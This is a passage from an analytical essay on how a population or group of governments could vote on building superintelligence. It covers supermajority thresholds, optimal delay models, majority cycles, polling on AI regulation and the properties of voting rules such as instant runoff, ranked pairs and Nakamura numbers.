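If voters can wait and a simple majority decides, the second vote has about a 50% chance of approving the project. The expected payoff from waiting is therefore half of −0.3, or −0.15. First-period winners vote to start at once because they would rather lose 0.1 than 0.15. If they are a majority, the group adopts a project that every voter expects to lose from. A two-thirds threshold prevents this, because the second vote would almost never reach it. The expected loss from waiting would then be close to zero, and everyone would reject the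 project.

Messner and Polborn find that if voters have a 50% chance of winning and all costs between 0 and 1 are equally likely, the best threshold on average lies between 7/11, about 64%, and two thirds. Simple majority would be best if voters could not wait, but with the option to wait it is the worst threshold, worse even than unanimity. Groups of more than five do better on average with one final vote than with the option to wait, even if they use the best threshold in each case.

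A high threshold can also backfire by helping a project pass. If a project is good on average, people who lose from it today may vote to start it now because they fear a later vote will fall short. Messner and Polborn show that a project can pass in the first period under a supermajority rule when it would have failed under simple majority. Supporters of superintelligence could likewise argue that if it isn't approved now, it never will be.

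The model gives a good reason to distrust simple majority when a question can be voted on again, but its best threshold of 64–67% is a poor guide for superintelligence. Gains and losses in the model are limited and fall on different people independently, whereas extinction would affect everyone. The best threshold is also closer to a simple majority if voters' preferences change less over time, and people with a moral objection to superintelligence may never change their minds.

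### When people learn only by trying

Supporters of building could reply that waiting teaches us little and that we have to try a technology to understand it. *Learning While Voting* (Strulovici 2009) studies a group that can learn about a risky option only by trying it. The group chooses continuously, by simple majority, between this option, which is good for some people and bad for others, and a safe option that gives everyone the same benefit. People learn that the risky option is good for them when they receive their first benefit from it, at a random time. Those still waiting become steadily more pessimistic. If the group goes back to the safe option, learning stops and the group stays there.

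Voters have two fears that someone deciding alone would not have. One is that those who benefit from the risky option may become a majority and impose it permanently on everyone else, which Strulovici calls the loser trap. The other is that a voter may find that the risky option benefits them, but the majority may abandon it, which he calls winner frustration. Both fears make people less willing to experiment, so the group tries the risky option less than would be best for its members overall.

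The effect can be large. Suppose the safe option gives everyone a benefit of 1, the risky option gives winners 2 and losers nothing, and people who try it learn almost instantly which they are. A person deciding alone would try the risky option even with a tiny chance of winning, because they could go back immediately if they lost. By Strulovici's formula, a group of 101 would refuse unless each member had at least a 49% chance of winning, barely below the 50% they would need if they could learn nothing from trying.

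His solution is to raise the number of votes needed to continue, on a schedule fixed in advance. If the risky option is good for enough people, the number of known winners should grow over time and keep up with the threshold. But rules that are optimal in theory may work less well in practice. *Collective experimentation* describes a laboratory test of a simpler model, where simple majority did better than the theoretically best rule, which allowed no votes partway through the experiment.

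Strulovici's model fits the gradual release of weaker AI systems, which people could withdraw if they caused harm. It fits superintelligence poorly because a majority in the model can always return to the safe option. The finding that groups experiment too little also depends on the news being good. Strulovici finds that when the news can be bad, groups may stop experimenting too early or too late. A dangerous AI could easily seem harmless for years, in which case stopping too late is the greater worry.

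### How long would people want to wait?

Even voters who agree about the risk can want very different delays. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) considers only the interests of people alive today. In its basic model, launching superintelligence either kills everyone or raises remaining life expectancy to 1,400 years. Each year of delay, safety work reduces the risk by a fixed percentage, but people keep dying of other causes.

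Let m₀ be the yearly death rate before a successful launch, m₁ the rate afterwards, p₀ the initial risk of catastrophe and r the continuous rate at which that risk falls. The delay that maximises life expectancy is:

t* = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r)/(m₀ − m₁)]

If the expression in square brackets is 1 or less, launching immediately is best. Suppose the risk is 50% today and falls by a tenth each year. Bostrom's average person, with 40 years left, should then wait 9.4 years, and the same formula gives the other rows:

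| Years left without superintelligence | Preferred delay | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 12.7 years | 13% |
| 40 | 9.4 years | 19% |
| 20 | 4.3 years | 32% |
| 10 | 4 months | 48% |

Health matters in the same way as age, so a young person with a fatal illness may want to launch as early as a very old person would. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, discounting future years by 3% lengthens the delay for a person with 40 years left from 9.4 to 11.3 years. If life after a successful launch would also be twice as good, the delay falls to 6.7 years, which suggests that people whose lives are hard now have more reason to hurry. Adding a typical aversion to risk raises the delay to 8.4 years.

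In the table, Delay, which waits 9.4 years, and Conditional, which waits until the risk falls to 19%, are the same policy if safety work goes as expected. If it goes more slowly, Delay reopens the vote while the risk is still above 19%, but Conditional keeps the ban in place.

A vote on the length of the delay alone should be fairly easy to settle. In this model, each person's life expectancy rises as the launch is delayed up to their preferred date and falls with further delay, so their rankings of the possible lengths are single-peaked and the median preferred length wins.

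Real people may not vote as the model predicts. In *Full speed ahead*, Haggstrom, who is 58, fears that AI will kill him before he is 65 and finds the case for speeding up "abhorrent". In Messner and Polborn's *Voting On Majority Rules* (2004), older people are more opposed to reforms that cost money first and pay off later, because they have less time to benefit. Older people could oppose superintelligence for the same reason if its cures took decades to arrive. Bostrom also notes that old people may prefer a longer wait for the sake of their grandchildren.

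### Can a group keep to its timetable?

People also differ in how patient they are, which can make a group change its plans even when nobody has learned anything. *Collective Dynamic Choice* (Jackson and Yariv, 2011) gives an example with two people. In a version adapted to superintelligence, one voter values a benefit a year away at 50% of the same benefit now, and another values it at 80%. Building now would give each voter a benefit of 10, and building more safely a year later would give each 15.

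If the group adds up its members' values, building now is worth 20 and waiting is worth 7.5 + 12 = 19.5, so it builds now. But if both dates are a year further away, building on the earlier date is worth 13 and building on the later date is worth 13.35, so the group plans to wait. When the earlier date arrives, the group builds instead, even though each person's preferences are consistent throughout.

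Jackson and Yariv prove that the problem also arises when a group combines its members' preferences in ways other than adding them up. Suppose the members discount the future at different rates, and the group respects unanimous preferences and ranks any two plans the same way no matter how long both are delayed. Then, under mild technical conditions, the group must follow one member's preferences and ignore everyone else's.

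Voting doesn't solve the problem. Suppose three timetables for superintelligence would bring these benefits:

| Timetable | First decade | Second decade | Third decade |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| B | 11 | 4 | 16 |
| C | 12 | 4 | 13 |

Three voters agree about all the facts and differ only in patience. One cares only about the first decade, one halves the value of benefits with each decade, and one counts all decades equally. The first ranks the timetables C, B, A, the second A, C, B, and the third B, A, C. B beats A, C beats B, and A beats C, each by two votes to one. Jackson and Yariv note that the problem is easier if each plan has a single payoff at one date.

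Millner and Heal (2016) reply in *Collective Intertemporal Choice* that a group can keep to its plans if it gives impatient people less weight at each later date. In the example with two people, the impatient voter's weight would have to fall to less than 1% of the patient voter's after ten years. That may suit a planner dividing an inheritance, but it is hardly acceptable in a public vote. The group could instead commit to a date at the start, but later voters could still undo that commitment.

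The opposite failure is endless postponement. Bostrom suggests that when the launch date arrives, the immediate danger may make people say "not today", and again at each new date. Postponement can also continue if the people in charge are always healthy enough to want to wait for decades, because by then they will have been replaced by equally healthy people who also want to wait. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* warns that a series of decisions can serve a person's lasting concerns very badly. A group could therefore end up with Never by repeatedly voting for Delay, even if 65 of 100 voters prefer Delay to Never, as in the first example.

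### Should building need more votes than stopping?

The case for a higher threshold for building is that a group may never be able to undo a mistaken decision to build. If it wrongly refuses, it can vote to build next year.

A higher threshold also reduces the risk that repeated votes will eventually approve building. Suppose support for building averages 45% and varies independently from year to year, following a normal curve with a standard deviation of four percentage points. Under simple majority, building has an 89% chance of winning at least once in twenty yearly votes. If it needs 55%, the chance falls to 12%. Requiring two simple majorities in a row instead would reduce the chance from 89% to 18%. Either rule would help less if support stayed high for years at a time.

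The higher threshold must apply specifically to building, because a rule that required a supermajority for any change would protect the companies already trying to build superintelligence. The group would first need to establish a halt, then require more votes to end it than to keep or restore it. Messner and Polborn's result doesn't directly support such a rule. When they allow for projects that the group may be able to end later, the best threshold is between 64% and 75%, but ending a project takes as many votes as starting it.

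Critics of unequal thresholds can fairly object that they favour one side. If building needs two thirds, 34 voters out of 100 can block the other 66 for as long as they like. People who expect superintelligence to save their lives would want a good reason for giving a minority that power.

They can also point out that deaths during a delay are irreversible. Bostrom puts deaths from all causes at 170,000 a day, or about 62 million a year. If superintelligence would prevent all of them, a year's delay could mean up to 62 million more deaths. In a world of eight billion people, the delay would save as many lives as it lost if it reduced the chance of extinction by about 0.8 percentage points. Much of the disagreement is therefore about whether another year would reduce the risk by that much. Counting future generations would strengthen the case for waiting.

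Refusing to build may also be harder to correct than it looks. Bostrom warns that a pause could drive the work into secret projects or less cooperative countries, or become a permanent ban without anyone formally deciding on one. If better chips and algorithms accumulated during the pause, progress could be dangerously abrupt when it ended.

These objections apply more strongly to a permanently high threshold than to one that starts high and falls. Waiting probably makes building much safer in the early years but adds less safety later, so the group could require 75% at first and lower the threshold a little each year until it reached a simple majority. A minority could then delay building but not block it indefinitely. But supporters of building could win by waiting for the threshold to fall, without persuading anyone new.

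## How likely is a majority circle on superintelligence?

Whoever sets the agenda has the most power when majorities prefer the options in a circle, so it matters how often real opinion produces one. Circles can't occur if everyone's rankings are single-peaked along the same line. In 1948 the Scottish economist Duncan Black proved that the middle voter's favourite then wins every pairwise vote.

### Why the middle voter's favourite wins

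When four options are arranged on a line, 8 of the 24 possible rankings are single-peaked, meaning that the voter likes options less the further they lie from the favourite in either direction. All the rankings in the first example are single-peaked on the line Build, Delay, Conditional, Never.

To see why Black's result holds, sort the voters by their favourites, from the Build end to the Never end, and assume an odd number so that one voter is in the middle. Suppose this voter's favourite is Conditional. The middle voter and everyone further towards the Never end prefer Conditional to Delay, because their favourites are Conditional or Never, and Delay is further from both than Conditional is. They form a majority, so Conditional beats Delay. The same majority prefers Conditional to Build, and the middle voter and everyone further towards the Build end form a majority that prefers Conditional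 to Never.

If we then remove Conditional, the rankings of the other three options are still single-peaked, so one of those three beats the other two. Repeating this gives a complete group ranking without a circle.

When the number of voters is even, there are two middle voters, and ties are possible if their favourites differ. In the first example, the middle voters are the 50th and 51st, and both favour Conditional. Counting from the Build end, the first 28 voters favour Build, the next 20 Delay and the next 17 Conditional.

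According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Sen later found a weaker condition that also prevents circles. For any three options, there must be one that all voters agree is not the best of the three, or not the middle one, or not the worst. The second example doesn't meet this condition, because Build, Conditional and Never each come first for one group, second for another and last for the third.

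### Do the four options lie on one line?

The most natural way to place the options on a line is by how long they make everyone wait before building superintelligence, from zero for Build to forever for Never. Delay and Conditional lie in between, but their order depends on how long the delay is and how long the conditions take to meet. A delay of a few months is almost the same as Build, while a delay of thirty years could easily last longer than it takes to meet the conditions.

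Voters who disagree about how long the conditions will take are therefore thinking of different lines, and this alone can cause a circle. Suppose that Delay means five years and that people care only about the length of the wait:

| Voters | Ideal wait | Expected wait under Conditional | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35 | None | 10 years | Build, Delay, Conditional, Never |
| 33 | 6 years | 10 years | Delay, Conditional, Build, Never |
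| 32 | 1 year | 1 year | Conditional, Build, Delay, Never |

Build beats Delay 67 to 33, Delay beats Conditional 68 to 32, and Conditional beats Build 65 to 35. No voter in this example worries about monopolies or has unusual values. If everyone expected the conditions to take ten years, the 32 who prefer Conditional to Delay would put Build first, and Build would win easily. If everyone expected them to take one year, Conditional would beat every other option. Agreement on either forecast would therefore end the circle.

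A circle can also arise when some voters think nobody will ever meet the conditions, and so see no difference between Conditional and Never. Suppose 44 voters rank Delay first and are indifferent between Conditional and Never, 33 rank Never, Conditional, Delay, and 23 rank Conditional, Delay, Never. Delay beats Never 67 to 33, and Conditional beats Delay 56 to 44. But Never beats Conditional 33 to 23, with the other 44 indifferent. Black's proof doesn't cover ties between two options on the same side of a voter's favourite.

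People may care about who builds superintelligence as well as when, like the 32 voters in the second example who fear a licensing monopoly. This adds a second dimension, which can make majorities unstable, as it did with the packages of conditions. However, a few such voters are not enough to create a circle. The one in the second example needs at least 16 of them. Conditional would be the majority winner if only 14 of the 32 kept their ranking and the other 18 ranked the options in the order Never, Conditional, Delay, Build.

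So rankings don't have to fit a line perfectly, and they almost never do. *Preference Restrictions in Computational Social Choice* (2022) reports that PrefLib, a widely used library of preference data, contains no set of complete rankings that is single-peaked.

### What Americans choose, two options at a time

In June 2026 the AI Policy Institute, a US research group, asked 1,007 likely voters to choose between approaches to AI in pairs, just as Condorcet would have done. The AI Policy Institute's *AI Toplines* (2026) gives the wording of the three approaches:

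- No regulation: AI systems "would not be subject to regulatory requirements", and users would bear all responsibility for illegal activity.
- Guardrails: companies would have to adopt safety measures and security standards when they build their most powerful models. These models would need protections against extreme risks, including the use of AI to create bioweapons and AI "evading human control".
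- Ban: building AI more powerful than today's would be illegal "for the time being". Companies could build it only "after more research has been conducted to prove that these systems would be safe".

| Pair | Result | Not sure |
|---|---|---|
| Guardrails against no regulation | Guardrails, 78–8 | 14% |
| Guardrails against ban | Guardrails, 66–21 | 13% |
| Ban against no regulation | Ban, 63–17 | 19% |

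Guardrails beat both alternatives, so these majorities do not form a circle. The smallest lead is 45 percentage points, which is far too large to be due to sampling error. Democrats, Republicans and independents all rank the three approaches in the same order.

The results also fit a single line from no regulation through guardrails to a ban. If respondents' rankings are single-peaked along that line, the 8% who prefer no regulation to guardrails like no regulation best, and the 21% who prefer a ban to guardrails like a ban best. The 63% who chose a ban over no regulation must then include about 42% of respondents who would rather have guardrails. The institute similarly concludes that people who chose the ban were mainly refusing to leave AI unregulated.

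The poll included parallel questions about new data centres in the respondent's community. Allowing them with no AI-specific rules lost to allowing them with AI guardrails by 73% to 6%, and to not allowing them by 57% to 21%. Guardrails beat a local ban by only 47% to 38%, but the opposite result would not have created a circle, because the ban would then have beaten both other options. A circle would need a majority to prefer having no AI-specific rules to one of the alternatives, and that option trails both by at least 36 points.

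The sponsor, the AI Policy Institute, has an interest in these results. In its 2024 press release *Voters Prefer AI Regulation that Mandates Safety Measures Over Industry Self-Regulation*, the institute wrote that its "core mission is to demonstrate that the general public has valid concerns" about AI and wants regulation. It also aimed to "pressure lawmakers to take action". It now describes itself as an independent research organisation, and its director separately runs an advocacy and lobbying group.

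The institute designed the questions, and its description of guardrails lists the dangers they would prevent without mentioning any drawbacks. This probably makes the 78–8 result too favourable. But the wording could hide a majority circle only if it biased the answers enough to reverse a lead of 45 points or more. The general concern about AI also appears in another survey. In September, AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) found in a random sample of 2,140 adults that about eight in ten want the US government to prioritise keeping AI under human control.

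A bigger limitation is that the three approaches differ from the four options for superintelligence:

- No regulation is close to Build, but it leaves the pace to companies and doesn't mention superintelligence.
- The ban works like Conditional, since it ends once research proves safety. But it covers every system more powerful than today's and doesn't require public support.
- Guardrails would allow development to continue under rules, which none of the four options does.
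- Nobody could choose a fixed delay or a permanent ban.

The poll therefore doesn't rule out a circle that involves Delay or Never. Another question did ask about AI smarter than humans, and 82% agreed that companies should not build it until they can demonstrate control, while 8% disagreed. People tend to agree with statements like this, and a supporter of Never could also agree. Still, the result suggests that the ban lost to guardrails partly because the ban would also have stopped much weaker systems.

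### How many people would need an unusual ranking?

The Future of Life Institute's 2025 poll offered both a conditional and a permanent ban on superhuman AI, but only as answers to a single question. If respondents' views lie on one line with Never at one end, the first 30% are at Never and the next 34% at Conditional, so the middle respondent is at Conditional. By Black's theorem, Conditional would then be the majority winner among the poll's answers and would beat Never by about 66% to 30%.

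A circle like the one in the second example would require Build to beat Conditional. Even if all 32% who gave one of the more permissive answers preferred Build to Conditional, more than half of those who said Never would have to depart from that line and prefer Build too. If the 16% who chose the ambiguous middle answer split evenly instead, Build would need more than four fifths of the Never supporters.

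These people would have to prefer building superintelligence today to building it once it is safe. Some may do so because they fear a monopoly, but it seems unlikely that most do. A circle in the opposite direction would need most people at the permissive end to prefer a permanent ban to a conditional one, which seems even less likely.

Disagreement about forecasts is a more realistic cause of a circle, because it doesn't require anyone to have surprising values. To find out how common it is, a pollster would have to include a delay of stated length among the options and ask people how long they expect it to take to meet the conditions.

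### How often do circles happen?

Theorists often start by assuming that every voter picks a ranking at random. We can then calculate the chance of no majority winner for three options and a very large electorate.

Consider Build's lead over Conditional and its lead over Never. A random ranking puts Build first or last two times out of three, which moves both leads in the same direction. One time out of three it puts Build in the middle, which moves them in opposite directions. The correlation between the leads is therefore 2/3 − 1/3 = 1/3, and the chance that both are positive is:

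1/4 + arcsin(1/3)/(2π) ≈ 30.4%

With three options, each has a 30.4% chance of beating both others. Only one option can do this, so the chance of a majority winner is three times that, or 91.2%, which leaves about a 9% chance of a circle. With four options, the chance of no majority winner is about 18%.

These figures are a poor guide to a real vote because the model assumes that opinion is evenly balanced on every pair. With a million voters, a typical lead in the model would be about 1,000 votes, or a tenth of a percentage point, and circles arise from these accidental leads. The leads in the AI Policy Institute's main comparisons were 45 to 70 points. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that even small systematic departures from random rankings can make circles much less likely. But some departures can make circles more likely. If most people's rankings resembled those in the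 second example, a large vote would almost always produce a circle.

Records of real ranked ballots are more useful. Todd and Volić (2026), in *BallotRank*, examined nearly 2,000 elections:

| Ballots | Number | Without a majority winner |
|---|---|---|
| United States, mostly for public office | 538 | 2 |
| Scottish local councils | 1,070 | 14 |
| Australian state and mayoral elections | 328 | 0 |
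| Online polls | 22,309 | 26% |

Fewer than 1% of the elections in the three sets had no majority winner. Both American exceptions were close. In a 2021 Minneapolis city council election with about 10,000 voters, Yusra Arab beat Cam Gordon by 225 votes, Gordon beat Robin Wonsley Worlobah by 73, and Worlobah beat Arab by 15. There would have been no circle if eight of the voters who preferred Worlobah to Arab had preferred Arab instead.

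The online polls were usually much smaller and had more options. Those with a majority winner had, on average, 33 ballots and nine options. Some of the polls without a majority winner probably ended in ties rather than circles. Even so, the 26% is a reason not to apply the low figure for public elections to a small group with a long list of options.

People can vote strategically, so ranked ballots can show a circle that isn't in voters' real preferences, or hide one that is. *On the prevalence of Condorcet's paradox* (Barbaro and Kurella, 2025) avoids most of this problem by using post-election surveys in which people rated parties or candidates on an 11-point scale. It converts the ratings of 424,413 respondents into rankings for 253 elections in 59 countries.

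Barbaro and Kurella found no circle in the 212 parliamentary elections and one in the 41 presidential elections, in Peru in 2011. That one disappeared when they weighted the survey to correct for under-represented groups of voters. Only five of the 8,099 sets of three parties or candidates formed a circle. Close results rarely changed these findings. In Germany in 2013, for example, the Christian Democrats beat the Social Democrats by 799 respondents to 772. When the data were resampled 10,000 times, the two parties often switched order, but no circle appeared, because both were well ahead of the other parties.

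They explain this by saying that opinion was roughly single-peaked. In the Netherlands in 2017, about 80% of respondents had single-peaked rankings of three leading parties, and fewer than 20% put the middle party last. Yet opinion usually had more than one dimension. Two dimensions were enough to describe the ratings in 34% of elections, and 49% needed three. So a second concern such as concentrated power doesn't by itself make a circle likely.

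Other research is slightly less reassuring. Barbaro and Kurella cite a study of 196 parliamentary elections, which found that usually no party strictly beat all the others, but at least one was always unbeaten. In *On the empirical relevance of Condorcet's paradox*, Van Deemen (2014) reviewed the earlier evidence and considered the question "still unsettled". In *An Empirical Example of the Condorcet Paradox of Voting*, Kurrild-Klitgaard (2001) found a real circle when a poll asked Danish voters to compare possible prime ministers in pairs, which shows that a large electorate can produce one.

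Almost all this evidence concerns parties and candidates, whom voters have known for years and can place on a scale from left to right. Superintelligence is new, and voters have no such scale for it and disagree about forecasts as well as values. A majority circle still seems unlikely in a large public vote on the four options, with a chance of perhaps a few per cent. It is more likely in a vote dominated by three or four blocs of countries, where one bloc changing its position can move a third of the votes.

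### Does discussion help?

Deliberation might make a circle less likely by getting people to think about the same question, even if they still give different answers. List, Luskin and colleagues (2012) tested this in *Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and the Possibility of Meaningful Democracy*. They used Deliberative Polls, which survey a sample of citizens before and after they discuss an issue with the help of balanced information. Participants' rankings were closer to single-peaked after the discussion.

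The change was larger among people who seemed to have deliberated more effectively, and growing agreement on the policy itself did not fully explain it. But List and colleagues found that the change was smaller for issues that were already prominent. Deliberation may therefore help less with superintelligence, which presidents and company heads now argue about in public.

The usual explanation is that discussion creates "meta-agreement", which is agreement about what the issue is. *On the elusive notion of meta-agreement* (Ottonelli and Porello, 2012) criticises this idea. For superintelligence, meta-agreement might not be enough. In the example with ideal waits, all 100 voters agree that the issue is how long to wait, but they still form a circle because they disagree about how long the conditions will take. Discussion would help most if it brought their forecasts closer together. It could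 also make a circle more likely, by leading people who had thought only about safety to worry about monopolies too.

### Do circles make majority verdicts meaningless?

William Riker thought the danger went well beyond the votes in which a circle occurs. In *Liberalism Against Populism* (1982), he argued that different fair methods can pick different winners from the same rankings, and that when there is a circle, the winner depends on the agenda or on strategic voting. People who see only the result can't tell whether this has happened, so Riker concluded that the value of voting lies in letting them remove their rulers.

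Riker supported this with cases from American history, including the Wilmot Proviso, an 1846 proposal to ban slavery in land taken from Mexico, and the presidential election of 1860, which Abraham Lincoln won. But nobody had recorded full rankings in these cases, so Riker had to infer them from votes and speeches.

In *Democracy Defended* (2003), Gerry Mackie re-examined the cases and argued that nearly all the claimed circles were mistakes. Mackie thought Riker had attributed implausible rankings to the people involved, and that more plausible rankings gave a majority winner. The UN's 80–79 vote on cloning shows how easily such disputes arise, because the result is consistent with rankings that make a circle and with rankings that don't.

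The later survey evidence supports Mackie on how often circles occur. Riker's point about hidden rankings is harder to dismiss. If a permanent ban beat building now by 52 to 48, the result alone would not show whether most voters preferred a third option. Surveys can resolve much of this uncertainty by asking a large sample to rank all the options before the vote, so that anyone can check whether the winner beats every alternative. If it does, the majority verdict has a fairly clear meaning.

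### Governments and people outside the United States

In a vote among governments, their rankings would depend partly on rivalry. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that each choose whether to race towards superintelligence or pause. There is a 15% chance of a catastrophe that harms both states if the winner raced, and no such risk if it paused. But a state that pauses while the other races is less likely to win.

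The choice depends on how bad a catastrophe would be compared with the benefit of winning safely, which counts as 1. For two equally capable states, the formulas of Roussel and colleagues give these thresholds:

| Situation | Both race if the cost is below | Both pause if the cost is above |
|---|---|---|
| Winner takes all, fairly predictable race | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| Loser gets 30% of the winner's benefit | 0.8 | 5.9 |
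| Winner takes all, less predictable race | 0.8 | 2.2 |

Between the two thresholds, each state will pause if it trusts the other to pause, and race if it doesn't. Above the higher threshold, each will pause whatever the other does. If one state is well ahead, there can also be a range where it pauses and the other races to catch up.

A binding worldwide vote would change the choice each state faces, because it would decide for both at once. By the same formulas, each state always prefers that both pause rather than that both race, however small the harm from a catastrophe, because their chances of winning stay the same and the risk disappears. A government that would race if it decided alone could therefore still sincerely vote for a ban that also bound its rival.

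This conclusion relies on the model's assumption that governments lose nothing by pausing together. A government that expected superintelligence to cure its ageing population, or to save it from a war it was losing, might vote against a pause. The model also has no option between racing and pausing, so it can't show whether governments' preferences would form a circle. Roussel and colleagues suggest adding one in which development continues with more safety work. Two of the seven authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for the prohibition.

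Americans make up only about 4% of the world's population, but there is much less evidence about public opinion elsewhere. Diffusion's *UK AI Compass Report*, based on a survey of 2,774 adults, found that most people in Britain favour more active regulation and have largely protective views on AI. That makes Build an unlikely winner there, but it doesn't show how people would rank the other three options.

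The world could have a majority circle even if every country had a clear majority winner. This would happen if there were three blocs of similar size, each unanimously holding a different one of the three rankings in the second example. A useful poll would therefore have people in many countries rank all four options, and would specify the exact length of the delay and the conditions.

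## Does any voting rule give a stable answer?

The result of a vote can be stable in three senses, and each gives a test for voting rules:

- Majority test: no majority would rather replace the result with one particular other option.
- List test: the result stays the same if somebody adds or removes an option that doesn't win.
- Honesty test: nobody could have got a result they like better by misreporting their ranking.

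A majority winner passes the majority test by definition. But when majority preferences form a circle, every option fails the test, so no rule can pass it. Any rule that follows the majority when only two options are left then fails the list test too. Suppose such a rule picks Build in the second example. If we take Conditional and Delay off the list, Never beats Build 65 to 35. If the rule picks Never and we take Build and Delay off the list, Conditional beats Never 68 to 32. In the same way, a rule that picks Conditional switches to Build when only those two are left, and a rule that picks Delay switches to Conditional.

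The Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem shows that no acceptable rule passes the honesty test for every electorate either. But the rules differ in which tests they fail and for which electorates.

### Six ways to count the same ballots

| Rule | How it works | First example | Second example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality | The option with the most first choices wins | Never, with 35 | Build, with 35 |
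| Two-round runoff | If no option has a majority of first choices, the top two meet in a second vote | Never, 52–48 over Build | Build, 67–33 over Conditional |
| Instant runoff | The option with the fewest first choices drops out, its ballots move to their next choice, and the count repeats | Delay, 65–35 over Never | Build, 67–33 over Conditional |
| Borda count | Options get 3, 2, 1 or 0 points for each place from first to last | Conditional, with 189 points | Conditional, with 201 points |
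| Approval | Voters approve as many options as they like (here, their top two) | Conditional, with 72 | Conditional, with 68 |
| Ranked pairs | Pairwise results count in order, largest lead first, except any that would complete a circle | Conditional | Build |

In the first example, three rules fail to elect the majority winner even though the majority preferences don't form a circle. The two-round runoff is perhaps the worst of the three here, because its second round offers only building now and a permanent ban. The first round eliminates both compromises, each of which 65 voters prefer to the ban.

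Instant runoff at least picks a compromise, but it fails the list test. Conditional drops out first and Delay wins, but if Never were not on the ballot, Conditional would have 52 first choices and win at once. The people who want a permanent ban therefore get their third choice instead of their second because their favourite was on the ballot.

The Borda count picks Conditional in both examples, but its winner can change when an option that nobody ranks first is removed. In the second example, if we remove Delay and give the remaining options 2, 1 or 0 points, Build wins with 102 points, ahead of Conditional with 101 and Never with 97. Conditional won with Delay on the ballot because of the points it got from voters who ranked it above Delay.

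The result of approval voting depends on how many options people approve. If everyone in the first example approves only their favourite, the result is the same as under plurality voting and Never wins. If everyone approves all but their worst option, Conditional and Delay tie with 100 approvals each. In the second example, Conditional leads Build by 68 to 67, so Build would win if two of the 35 Build supporters stopped approving Conditional, which they would have good reason to do. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, approval voting removes the reason to misreport only if each voter sorts the options into two classes and doesn't care which option within a class wins.

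### Breaking a circle at its weakest point

In the second example, ranked pairs first accepts Conditional over Delay, 100 to 0. It then accepts Conditional and Delay over Never, 68 to 32 each, followed by Build over Conditional and Delay, 67 to 33 each. The last result, Never over Build by 65 to 35, would complete a circle, so the rule skips it. The final ranking is Build, Conditional, Delay, Never.

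Several related rules also use the size of each lead. *Stable Voting and the Splitting of Cycles* (Holliday, Mossé and colleagues, 2025) describes Split Cycle, which ignores a pairwise win if it is the narrowest in any circle. This can leave several options undefeated, so other rules choose among them. One is Schulze's rule, which compares chains of wins and rates each chain by its narrowest win. *Axiomatizations of a simple Condorcet voting method* (Holliday, 2025) proposes a rule that is easier to explain to voters. It chooses the option with the most pairwise wins and breaks ties by choosing the one with the smallest loss.

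All of these rules choose Build in the second example. Build and Conditional each win two pairwise votes, but Build's one loss is by 30 votes and Conditional's is by 34. This is a reasonable way to break a circle, but 65 voters would still prefer a permanent ban to Build.

Most of these rules always agree when there are three options and no ties, but they can disagree when there are four. Suppose that three of the 32 voters who rank Never first swap their second and third choices, so that they prefer Conditional to Build. Build now beats Conditional by only 64 to 36, so Conditional's loss is smaller than Build's loss to Never. Schulze's rule and Holliday's proposal switch to Conditional, but ranked pairs still chooses Build. It first accepts Build's win over Delay and Delay's win over Never, so it still skips Never's win over Build.

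All 100 voters prefer Conditional to Delay, yet removing Delay changes the ranked pairs winner from Build to Conditional.

Before the three voters changed their minds, Conditional and Delay were clones, because every voter ranked them next to each other. Instant runoff, ranked pairs and Schulze's rule all handle exact clones. If the ballot in the first example splits Never into a broad and a narrow ban, instant runoff recombines their votes and Delay still wins. Under the two-round runoff those votes stay split, so the top two become Build and Delay, and the winner changes from Never to Delay.

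However, people rarely agree perfectly about which options are alike. Delemazure (2026), in *Independence of Approximate Clones*, found no exact clones in 1,070 Scottish local elections, even though parties often put up several candidates. He also proves that under instant runoff, ranked pairs and Schulze's rule, with four or more options, removing one of two near-clones can change the result, however few voters rank something between them. But in the real votes he studied, the nearer two candidates were to being clones, the less likely removing one was to change the result. And if there is a majority winner, removing a losing option can't change the result under any pairwise rule.

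### Raising the threshold

A group could require a large majority to replace one option with another. Kenjiro Nakamura showed in 1979 that the majority needed to rule out circles depends on the number of options. A set of voters is winning if it is large enough to get its way. The Nakamura number is the smallest number of winning sets that can be chosen so that no voter belongs to all of them. *The Nakamura numbers for computable simple games* (2011) states Nakamura's theorem that a rule can always find an unbeaten option if and only if there are fewer options than this number.

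With 100 voters, the numbers are:

| Votes needed | Nakamura number | Most options it can always handle |
|---|---|---|
| 51 | 3 | 2 |
| 67 | 4 | 3 |
| 75 | 4 | 3 |
| 76 | 5 | 4 |
| 100 | Infinite | Any number |

Raising the threshold from 75 votes to 76 prevents a circle among the four options. When 75 votes are enough, four winning groups can each leave out a different 25 voters, as in the earlier circle of 75–25 votes, so nobody belongs to all four. When 76 are needed, each winning group leaves out at most 24 voters, so the four groups leave out at most 96 and at least four people belong to every group. A circle would require those people to prefer the options in a circle themselves, which nobody with a consistent ranking does.

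With four options, then, only a threshold above three quarters guarantees an unbeaten option, but it may leave several unbeaten. In the first example, the largest pairwise majority is 72, so all four options are unbeaten. In the second, Conditional beats Delay, which leaves three unbeaten. The rule gives no reason to choose among unbeaten options, so the status quo stays. In the first example, building could continue although 72 of 100 voters would prefer a conditional ban. If a ban is already in force, it stays in place under the same rule.

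Raising the threshold only for Build works better in the second example. Suppose Build needs 70 votes to beat another option, because it may be irreversible, while every other option needs a simple majority. Build's 67 votes against Conditional are then too few, and Conditional beats both Delay and Never, so Conditional is the only unbeaten option. This won't always work, because Delay, Conditional and Never could beat one another in a circle.

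### Leaving it to chance

Instead of forcing a circle to produce a winner, the group could give each option a chance of winning. A maximal lottery chooses these chances so that no other option is more popular on average. Let m(x, y) be the number of voters who prefer x to y minus the number who prefer y to x, and let p(x) be the chance of choosing x. The lottery must satisfy, for every option y:

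Σ p(x) × m(x, y) ≥ 0, summing over all options x

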